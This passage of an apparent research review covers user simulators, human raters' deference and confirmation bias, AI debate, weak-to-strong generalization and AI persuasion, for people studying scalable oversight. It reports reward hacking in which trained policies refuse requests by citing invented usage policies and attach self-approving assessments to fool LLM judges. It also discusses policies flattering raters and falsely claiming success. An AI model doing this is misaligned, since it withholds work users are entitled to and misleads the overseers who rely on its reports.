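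Simulated customers rated the service more positively than people did, but not on every question. Zhou and colleagues looked more closely at one model, GPT-5.1, and found that it rated the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale. It also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were 0.15 points lower than people's.

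The human sample is also limited, because all the participants lived in the United States and were acting out someone else's request. The researchers kept only conversations that GPT-5 classified as acceptable. In a test, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted, so the filter may have removed some real but unusual behaviour.

### Model capability and realism

More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers. In the GPT family, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7, below the older and weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8.

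Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person did not solve the problem. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and emotional language became rarer instead of more common. The overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Zhou and colleagues tested only one prompt on one model, so a better prompt might work.

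### Behaviour that simulators leave out

An average can look right even when some kinds of user are missing, so Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared how often real and simulated users showed each of many behaviour patterns. They started with 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with OpenAI models. They gave each of 24 simulators the real users' goals and had it hold its own conversations with an assistant.

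A language model then described the user's behaviour in every conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. An algorithm sorted these descriptions into 500 groups. To check the groups, the researchers showed people three descriptions, two from the same group, and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly 86.7% of the time.

The researchers measured the gap between real and simulated users with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if both are spread across the groups in the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a gap of 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, with a gap of 0.246. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, came closest on writing, with a gap of 0.411. That result may overstate how well UserLM-8b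 imitates users, because it was itself trained on WildChat conversations.

In coding tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced some uncooperative behaviour well, such as rejecting a proposed solution or pointing out an error. It largely failed to reproduce users' terse messages, businesslike tone and orders. It also added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm that real users seldom showed, so simulated users can be unrealistically pleasant even when they disagree with an assistant.

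Part of the measured gap may exist because the real and simulated users talked to different assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, whereas the simulated users talked to a much newer Qwen model. Some real users may have been curt because they were correcting an older model's repeated mistakes, a reason the simulated users never had. The comparison between two sets of real users can't rule this out, since both talked to the older models.

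Larger simulators were consistently closer to people in only two model families, Gemma and gpt-oss. In a preliminary test, a small Qwen model imitated users on writing tasks better before its training as an assistant than after. That would help explain why a better assistant isn't always a better simulated user.

Many simulators behave alike, so an assistant that does well with several of them may have been tested on much the same behaviour each time. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the gap was below 0.10, far smaller than the gap between any simulator and real users. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the gap with real users on coding only from 0.246 to 0.226.

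Rankings of simulators also depend on the setting. HumanLM-opinion, another model trained to imitate people, had the lowest User-Sim Index of all 31 customers on τ-bench, at 46.9. But its gap on coding conversations was 0.247, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Acting out a detailed customer role and behaving like a typical person asking for code seem to be different skills.

### Training with different simulators

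A simulator could lack some human behaviour and still be good enough for training assistants. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users, then had people compare the resulting assistants.

All the main simulators were built on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. The simplest was a prompt to play a user with a given goal. Two others made the role-play more realistic by starting with a real user's first message, and one of these also gave the simulated user a personality, such as being impatient. For the last, the researchers fine-tuned the model to predict what real WildChat users had written. The assistant was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with GRPO in conversations of up to five exchanges.

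In the human study, 283 people each worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. At every turn they chose the better answer, and the conversation continued from that answer. The assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one in 50.6% of choices, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the untrained one in 58.1% of choices and the role-play-trained one in 57.3%.

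Testing with some user simulators could have hidden this difference. The table shows each assistant's average score, out of 100, from language-model judges.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with role-play | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |

When tested with the role-playing user, both trained assistants seem to have improved by 20 points, and they score almost the same. A developer who tested only with that simulator would have no reason to pay for real conversations. When tested with the fine-tuned user, the assistant trained on role-play scores almost ten points lower than the other.

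Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult real conversations in which each assistant writes the next answer and language models check it against a list of requirements. The assistant trained with basic role-play had a win rate of 55.4% against the untrained assistant, compared with 61.3% for role-play with real first messages and personalities and 68.4% for the fine-tuned simulator. Using a larger fine-tuned simulator increased the win rate to 75.0%, but using a larger role-playing one didn't improve it significantly. WildBench probably favours the fine-tuned simulator because its conversations, like the simulator's training data, come from WildChat users, although the researchers kept the WildBench conversations out of training. The human study doesn't depend on WildChat in this way, but it covered only writing.

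Personality prompts helped with training here, but one such prompt lowered the User-Sim Index on τ-bench. Similarly, UserLM-8b was trained much like the fine-tuned simulator that produced the best assistant, yet it scored only 62.0 on the index, below the 69.5 of a role-playing Qwen model of about the same size. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, but a simulator's resemblance to people on one task may be a poor predictor of how useful it is for training on another.

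The experiment tests what simulated users write, not how they rate. The reward came from two language models that had the user's full goal and the whole conversation. The results show that unrealistic users can waste training, but not whether an assistant would learn to exploit a simulated user's ratings or whether the same exploit would work on people.

### Leniency and exploitation

A simulated user who praises almost everything could exaggerate some forms of exploitation and hide others, so experimenters can't assume that such a simulation overstates the problem. This is an inference from how the ratings enter training, since none of these experiments varied a simulator's leniency and checked the resulting policies with people.

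Training depends only on differences in score, so uniform leniency affects it only once ratings reach the top of the scale. Suppose people would give an honest answer 4 out of 5 and a clumsy, misleading one 2. A simulator that rates two points higher gives them 5 and 4, which halves the difference. If it rates three points higher, both get 5, and the policy no longer gets a lower score for misleading the user. Behaviour that real users would have discouraged can then persist, and an experiment would overstate how far it would spread with human feedback.

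The same limit on the rating scale can also hide an incentive to flatter. Suppose people would rate a plain answer 3 and a flattering one 4, but a simulator rates both 5. Human ratings would reward flattery, while the simulator's ratings would not train the policy to flatter. Pairwise choices, such as those made by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators or the shopping customer, have no maximum score, but they can still miss differences that people care about.

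If simulated users lack behaviours that real users show, a study can miss exploitation regardless of the scale. A policy can't learn to placate angry customers with promises it won't keep if no simulated customer ever gets angry. If simulated customers supply every detail at the start, the policy has fewer chances to guess an answer and present it as fact. And if all the simulated users are alike, the policy can't learn to single out gameable users.

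Because GPT-5.1 judged task completion more strictly than the human customers did, simulations may also understate the risk of training agents to claim success falsely. Many of the τ-bench customers who reported success when the program recorded a failure may have been right, since the program accepts only the expected result. But some may have believed an agent that wrongly told them the task was done. If so, training on human reports would reward false claims of success more often than training on GPT-5.1's reports would.

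## Human judges who defer to the system or hold prior beliefs

The τ-bench customers who reported success when the program recorded a failure may have simply believed the agent. People who can't easily check an answer tend to go by how reliable the system seems, so their error rate depends on the system they are judging. Researchers have measured this in experiments on scalable oversight, the search for ways that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses one influential experiment and reports two new ones. A longer version, *Confirmation bias* (2025), gives more of the results.

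### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In the earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. People using the chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone, and Bowman and colleagues thought cross-examining the chatbot had helped.

Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who questioned the chatbot more did worse. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a replication with a stronger model. It did not appear on questions about long stories, where people could not have known the answers beforehand.

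Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer if they knew it and otherwise accepted the chatbot's. They infer this from the length of the conversations, but people probably ask more about hard questions, and they would get more of those wrong whatever strategy they used. Even so, the strategy could produce the original result without any skill at spotting the chatbot's mistakes.

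Suppose a rater faces 100 questions with two options each and knows the answers to 40. If she guesses on the other 60, she will get about 70 right in total. An older chatbot gets 75% right on both the questions she knows and the rest. If she copies its answers on the 60 she doesn't know, she gets 40 + 45 = 85 right, which is more than she or the chatbot would get alone. A newer chatbot correctly answers all 40 questions she knows and 90% of the other 60. The table compares her with a scripted annotator that accepts every right answer and rejects 40% of wrong ones.

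| | Older chatbot | Newer chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, chatbot alone | 75 | 94 |
| Right answers, rater who defers | 85 | 94 |
| Chatbot's errors | 25 | 6 |
| Errors the rater catches | 10 | 0 |
| Errors the script catches, on average | 10 | 2.4 |

The rater is more accurate with the newer chatbot, but she no longer catches any errors. The script still catches 40% of them.

The script and the rater would also train a policy differently, even with the older chatbot, where they catch the same number of errors. With the script, a wrong answer to any question lowers the chance of approval by 40 percentage points, so the policy always gains by being right. With the rater, a wrong answer has no chance of approval on the 40 questions she knows, but being wrong makes no difference on the other 60. An experiment with the script would therefore suggest that noisy feedback still teaches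 correctness on every question, whereas the rater's feedback teaches it only on those she could have answered without help.

### Checking an assistant that is usually right

For their preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each. Participants estimated how likely each option was to be correct, questioned GPT-3.5, and then gave new estimates. The researchers told them that the assistant was usually right but not always. Each person's set contained exactly three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

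Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying GPT-3.5's original answers. Questioning the assistant helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but it also made the wrong ones more believable. Recchia and colleagues report that the log-odds people gave GPT-3.5's answer rose by 1.51 on average when the answer was right and by 0.80 when it was wrong. Someone who started at 50% would move to 82% for a right answer and 69% for a wrong one.

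Each of the 192 people had one question that GPT-3.5 had originally got wrong, and 72 of them answered theirs correctly. In 40 of those 72 conversations, the person caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself or worked out the answer from several of its replies. In another 20, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. Questioning therefore got people past a wrong answer in only about one case in five (40 of the 192). The researchers also warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a system that was consistently wrong.

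Half of the participants first read arguments that GPT-3.5 had written for both options. They moved less towards its original answer than the other half did, and they were more accurate when that answer was wrong, although this last result comes from an exploratory analysis. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher.

In the main experiment, 106 British freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks, for $17.50 a question. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right on 36 of the 48, and said how confident they were in each option. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave their final confidence. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without. Experts who looked at the lists for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39% of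 the points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. This also happened among the later participants, who could earn another $15 for each correct answer. In their written explanations, people commonly said that they had found nothing against the answer and so trusted it more. One wrote of a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

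### Reasonable trust and confirmation bias

Finding nothing against an answer is some reason to trust it. Suppose that researchers find a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and, misleadingly, for 5% of right ones. A researcher who is 75% sure of an answer and finds no contradiction should become 80% sure. This will happen with 70% of wrong answers, even to a careful researcher. With the other 30%, the researcher finds a contradiction and should become only 33% sure. Averaged over all wrong answers, the researcher's log-odds that the answer is right should fall by 0.32.

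The same is true for any rates of contradiction, as long as the researcher knows them and they differ between right and wrong answers. The rise that Recchia and colleagues measured therefore suggests that participants gave too much weight to finding nothing, or too little to the evidence against the answer. The team calls this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. However, GPT-4 got only twelve questions wrong, and misleading web pages about a few of them could have raised confidence without this bias.

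Ten more people answered the same questions by doing their own research, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They were about as accurate, at 73%, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, against 4 and 6 in the groups that saw GPT-4's answers. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two scored below 60%. The group was small, and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random. But if seeing GPT-4's answers did make people's scores more alike, it probably also led them to make more of the same errors, which adding raters would not correct.

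Even a rater without confirmation bias should defer more to a system with a better record. If a system is right 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 that its answer is correct. Evidence that favours the other option by 4 to 1 lowers those odds to 3 to 4, so the rater should reject the answer. If the system is right 95% of the time, the odds start at 19 to 1 and the same evidence lowers them to 19 to 4, so the rater should accept the answer with 83% confidence. Raters therefore need stronger evidence to catch an error by a more accurate system, whereas a scripted annotator that tests only the answer gives the same verdict whatever the system's record.

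### Learning a trick and coming to trust

A rater's trust can also lead them to stop checking a system's answers. Suppose a rater estimates the system's error rate as (errors found + 1) / (answers checked + 2), a common rule for small samples, and stops checking when the estimate falls below 5%. If the first 19 answers are right, the estimate is 1/21, or 4.8%, and the rater stops. If the system then gets worse, the rater won't find out. This is a particular risk during training, because the policy keeps changing and its early record may no longer describe it.

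The evidence that people learn to spot a repeated trick is mostly indirect. ChatGPT users noticed the flattery in the April 2025 update within days, and shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment lowered their ratings once the researchers told them that a product lacked the feature they needed. But raters who move on after judging an answer may never learn that it was wrong. *Bias in the Loop* found that showing people three errors at the start had almost no effect on how they worked afterwards. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers also kept roughly the same preferences throughout a long project. None of these studies measured how the same raters' responses changed as they saw one trick repeatedly.

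There is better evidence that people trust a system they believe is usually right than that their trust grows with experience. Recchia and colleagues compared people's confidence before and after they researched the same question. They found that research strengthened people's belief in an answer, but this doesn't show that people trusted GPT-4 more in the last week than in the first.

Even if raters learn, their ratings may not improve. Suppose 100 answers contain quotations, and 20 of them have invented ones. A rater who notices this and rejects every answer with a quotation avoids 20 bad answers but also rejects 80 good ones. The policy would then learn to leave out all quotations, including real ones that a rater could have checked. A rater who learned to look up each quotation would penalize the policy for inventing them. Experimenters therefore can't assume that a scripted annotator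 overestimates how much a policy would exploit human raters just because the script never learns.

### Debates over contested claims

People also bring their own beliefs to a question. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. They chose 68 Americans from 650 they had surveyed. Half held mainstream views, and the other half believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work.

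In some sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. In others, two GPT-4o debaters argued for opposite sides. Both formats had three rounds, in which the judges could ask questions but could not see the sources. The judges gave a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the three rounds.

| Judges and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Changed their verdict | Moved towards the truth |
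|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, one adviser | 63% | 56% | 38% | 47% |
| Mainstream, debate | 64% | 71% | 24% | 59% |
| Sceptical, one adviser | 59% | 64% | 35% | 50% |
| Sceptical, debate | 62% | 69% | 28% | 60% |

The last column counts sessions in which a judge became more confident in the right answer or less confident in the wrong one.

The two groups were about equally accurate at the start, but a single adviser seemed to mislead the mainstream judges more easily. When judges began with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, 39.5% of the mainstream judges kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of the sceptics. But the difference in how the format affected the two groups was not significant (p = 0.13), so it is uncertain how much their prior beliefs mattered.

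The evidence of deference is stronger. The detailed results imply that judges ended up agreeing with the single adviser in 73% of sessions, although it was right in only 49%. They accepted its position 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong. Judges switched to the adviser's side in about 60% of sessions where it disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often made judges resist.

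These rates are close to those in the experiment with GPT-3.5, where participants agreed with about 82% of the right answers and, counting anyone who ended up undecided, 62% of the wrong ones. In both experiments, a right answer was only about 20 percentage points more likely to be approved than a wrong one. A policy trained on such judgments would therefore get about a fifth as much reward for correctness as it would from a perfect checker. The match may be a coincidence, since the subjects and conversation formats were quite different.

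A single adviser also made people's confidence less accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the person was right and 0 if they were wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with one adviser and improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with a debate.

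Debate may not be the only reason for its better results. The judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had also practised on an adviser that often argued for falsehoods, and may have learned to be more suspicious. Their accuracy before the debates was only slightly higher than the accuracy before the single-adviser sessions, but they could still have been harder to mislead. A later version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports an advantage of 4 to 10% for debate.

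### Personas and human mistakes

Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. In some runs, they gave it a persona copied from one of the participants, including the person's age, education, politics, religion and answers to the COVID-19 survey. In debates, these persona judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters also knew the persona. People were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

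The personas therefore did not reproduce people's average accuracy, and GPT-4o came closer without one. To see whether either version made the same mistakes as people, we can combine accuracy with label agreement. The verdict is either true or false, so two judges who are both wrong must agree. The share of debates that both get wrong is therefore

both wrong = (agreement + human error rate + model error rate − 1) / 2

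Persona judges agreed with people on 66.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona on 67.9%.

| GPT-4o as debate judge | Accuracy | Share of people's errors it also made | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a persona | 70% | 47% | 30% |
| With a persona | 77–79% | 29–31% | 21–23% |

GPT-4o thus shared fewer than half of people's mistakes without a persona and fewer than a third with one. Both figures are above chance, so their mistakes overlapped somewhat, but less with personas. Two people would not make all the same mistakes either. The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures cover the same debates. It may also understate how similar the judges were, because they asked their own questions and may have seen different arguments about the same claim.

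In the single-adviser sessions, giving GPT-4o a persona raised its agreement with human judges from 52.2%, about chance, to 64.7%. Agreement rose more for judges with mainstream views (from 53.7% to 67.4%) than for sceptics (from 50.7% to 62.0%). In debates, a persona lowered agreement with sceptics from 70.4% to 64.8%, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

Rahman and colleagues see the persona judges' higher accuracy as promising for supervising advanced AI. In an experiment on exploitation, it would be a drawback, because a judge that catches more errors than people do could make a policy look less able to mislead people. GPT-4o without a persona had almost the same average accuracy as people, but it correctly judged more than half of the debates that they got wrong. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this difference and think it a good substitute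 for human judges.

The personas may have failed to reproduce people's errors because they described who people were and what they believed about COVID-19, but not how carefully they read or how readily they deferred to the system. An experimenter could add deference by making a simulated annotator more likely to accept an answer when the system has a good record and the question is outside the annotator's assigned knowledge. The acceptance rates for right and wrong answers in these experiments give a rough starting point, but the experimenter would still have to check whether people and the simulated annotator accept the same wrong answers on new questions.

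## When the policy is more capable than its raters

In most experiments so far, researchers could establish the right answer with unit tests, the full text of a story, or a reader who had no time limit. If a future policy writes a million lines of code that no person can follow, its raters will have no such way to check it. Nobody can run that experiment yet, so researchers reason about it from how today's models learn from wrong labels.

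### Majorities of wrong labels

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a dialogue on the forum LessWrong between two invented characters. Doomimir, who expects advanced AI to be fatal, argues that raters will approve some actions that only look good, so training pushes a model towards predicting what earns approval. Simplicia replies that neural networks can learn despite huge numbers of wrong labels. They can learn to read handwritten digits from twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings should cause more than a small loss of performance.

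The dialogue ends without an answer, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, offers one in a comment beneath it. He argues that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", so the model that best predicts human answers will also predict the errors and give high scores to whatever makes people err. The dialogue's author replies that this is one of two things a network might learn. Paul Christiano described both in 2015, using the example of a system that labels videos. It might learn what is in the video or what a person would say is in it. Only the second kind of system would label a video "apple" because the video showed a written offer of $100 for doing so. The dialogue's author considers it an open empirical question which kind training produces.

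The digits show that the disagreement depends on how the wrong labels are distributed. Suppose each image of a 1 has one correct label and twenty noisy ones, spread evenly over the ten digits. The label "1" then appears three times and every other digit twice, so a network that learns the most common label is right. Now suppose that four of the twenty noisy labels are "7", and "1" still appears three times. The share of wrong labels is the same, but "7" is now the most common label, so the network learns to classify a 1 as a 7.

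A comparison of two answers has only two possible labels, so a model's errors depend on whether most raters prefer the worse answer in similar cases. Sometimes most do. In the COVID-19 experiment, people ended up accepting 63% of the wrong positions that a single AI adviser argued for. For other errors, most raters choose correctly, and a model with enough data can learn the right preference despite the minority's mistakes. Simplicia and Yudkowsky could therefore both be correct about different errors.

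Simplicia's evidence also leaves out the step where a policy is trained against the reward model. Researchers test a digit classifier on ordinary digits that somebody else wrote, but a policy writes the answers that its reward model scores, so it can shift towards the few that the reward model gets wrong.

### A weak model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, looked for a version of the problem that researchers at OpenAI could already study. A small model played the human supervisor. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do, and compared the three accuracies:

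performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one test with photographs, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between supervisor and ceiling, or about 42%, while a student that only copied its supervisor would have recovered none.

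The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 40% when the two models were closer in size |
| Predicting people's preferences between ChatGPT answers | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% |

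The language results support Simplicia's view. They improved further when Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The preference task is the closest to RLHF, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. But they trained only reward models, and did not train a policy to raise the reward score. Their results show how much of a supervisor's error a reward model learns, but not how that error would affect a policy.

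Students did copy some errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the preference task and 15 more on the language questions, but finding the peak required the correct labels. But larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Some of the remaining agreement may not be copying, because two models can fail the same hard question independently.

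### Errors a student can reproduce

Burns and colleagues suspected that the outcome depended on the kind of errors in the labels as well as their number, and tested this with artificial supervisors. In the simplest test, they fitted linear classifiers to the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the features and the student used all of them, so the student could reproduce all the supervisor's answers by ignoring the extra features. For comparison, they made a second set of labels by flipping correct ones at random until the accuracy matched the supervisor's. A third set combined the supervisor's errors with random flips.

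| Errors in the labels | Student trained on them |
|---|---|
| Ones the student can reproduce | Little better than the supervisor |
| Random, at the same accuracy | Much better than the labels |
| Reproducible errors with random flips added | Close to the supervisor without the flips |

With reproducible errors, the student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have copied some mistakes.

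The most informative case for simulated annotators is a mixture of random flips and systematic errors. Suppose a supervisor is right 80% of the time and somebody then flips a random fifth of its labels. The labels are now 68% correct (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A student with enough data can undo the flips and get back to about 80%, but it keeps the supervisor's own errors. If the labels were 68% correct because of random flips alone, the student could do much better than 80%. AlpacaFarm's noisy annotators are such a mixture, with random flips added to the language models' own preferences. Collecting more labels would reduce the effect of the flips but not of the preferences.

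In a second test, on the language questions, Burns and colleagues kept the number of errors equal to the weak model's but put them on random questions, on the longest or shortest ones, or on those where the fully trained large model was least confident or most confidently right. The share of the gap that the student recovered varied widely. When all the long questions had wrong labels, the student started copying the errors much faster than it copied a weak model's errors. With random errors, it often kept improving throughout training.

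A planted length bias is therefore among the easiest errors for a student to learn, and random flips are the hardest. Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast in their 2026 reinforcement learning runs, with a checker that accepted any answer containing a keyword. Human errors probably fall in between. A preference for confident writing may be almost as easy to learn as a length rule, while a slip by one tired rater is close to random.

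In the last test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question and asking the student for its own. The student then recovered 0.2% of the gap, compared with about 20% on the original questions. With the extra reward for confidence, it recovered 4.6% (the margin of error includes zero), compared with about 80% on the original questions.

A chatbot user who states a mistaken belief and then rates the reply provides much the same cue as the experiment did, because the message contains the rater's opinion. The effect should be weaker than in the experiment, since real users do this only some of the time and their ratings don't always follow their stated opinions.

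### Predicting people and predicting small models

Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for superhuman models. Their students had learned from human writing and had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of a smaller language model. A future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, including their mistakes. Human errors could then be as easy to reproduce as the supervisor's errors in the linear test. The finding that larger students copied fewer mistakes might not hold, or could even reverse.

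*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* raises a second concern, that the students had probably seen similar questions with human answers during their original training, which would make the right answers easier to bring out. Superhuman knowledge would not be written down in this way, so it might be harder to bring out. The photograph test partly addresses this concern, because the student in that test had never seen a label before and still recovered part of the gap.

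As one check, Burns and colleagues proposed having third graders supervise the strongest models and seeing whether the results looked similar. Wen and colleagues' reading experiment resembled this check because some of the training judgments came from people with limited access to the story. But the policy also saw little of the story, so the experiment cannot show what a well-informed policy learns from badly informed people.

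Helping raters does not remove the difficulty. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Hilton and Irving say that systematic human error is also a weak point of debates between models.

### An exploit that the researchers had tried to rule out

Planted biases show that a policy can find an error someone put there deliberately, but not whether training also finds errors that nobody planted. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object is an early case of training finding an unplanted error, and a much larger experiment with language models as the evaluators has since produced another.

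In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in place of human raters to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used the predictions as the reward for training policies. Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

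In the runs with judges that scored without reasoning first, gpt-oss-120b's scores followed the usual overoptimisation curve. Policies trained on the reasoning judges earned very high scores from gpt-oss-120b on both training and new prompts, so the training would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the scores.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the policies had learned to refuse the request by claiming it broke a usage policy, which they invented to fit the request, and to add an assessment stating that the refusal was appropriate. The strategy also worked on a different evaluator, GPT-4.1, which judges the public benchmark Arena-Hard. On the benchmark's creative writing part, a trained version of Llama 3.1 8B beat the reference model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, about 90% of the time, which placed it above much stronger models such as o4-mini.

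The researchers had not planted this weakness, and they had tried to prevent something like it by adding a rule and some formatting safeguards to the judge's instructions after early runs produced answers aimed at winning high scores. Ordinary accuracy checks also did little to reveal the problem. After training, the two kinds of judge differed much less in how well they agreed with gpt-oss-120b than they had before, yet they led to very different policies.

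In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the policy exploited the gap between the reward model and the evaluator it imitated. In this experiment, judges led to high scores only when they were trained with access to gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, and the policy then exploited gpt-oss-120b itself. The judges probably imitated gpt-oss-120b closely enough to pick up its weaknesses. If so, a reward model that captured human judgment very well would have fewer errors of its own to exploit, and training would push the policy more toward exploiting people's errors.

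The policy had 8 billion parameters and its evaluator about 120 billion, so a policy need not be more capable than its evaluator to exploit it. The exploitation did involve many attempts, since the longest runs used batches of 1,024 for 1,200 training steps and must have produced at least 1.2 million answers. Liu and colleagues also left out the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model because they had found no benefit from it.

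The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can find an unplanned weakness and that the resulting trick can fool an evaluator that had no part in training. However, both of the evaluators it fooled came from OpenAI, which may have trained the same weakness into both. None of this is evidence about people. Somebody who asks for a short story and receives a refusal with an invented rule attached can see that there is no story. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers penalized the refusal of a reasonable request more heavily than a factual error, so this trick would probably have failed with them. To find out how human raters would respond, somebody would have to show them the answers.

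### AI against expert persuaders

A policy that set out to mislead people would benefit from being persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the best measurements of that skill. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy, then did so again after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

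The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy positions, prepared for about eight hours and practised on real participants. Many of them returned for a second round after coaching that let them argue with the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

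| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment only, so it isn't directly comparable with the shift beside it. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

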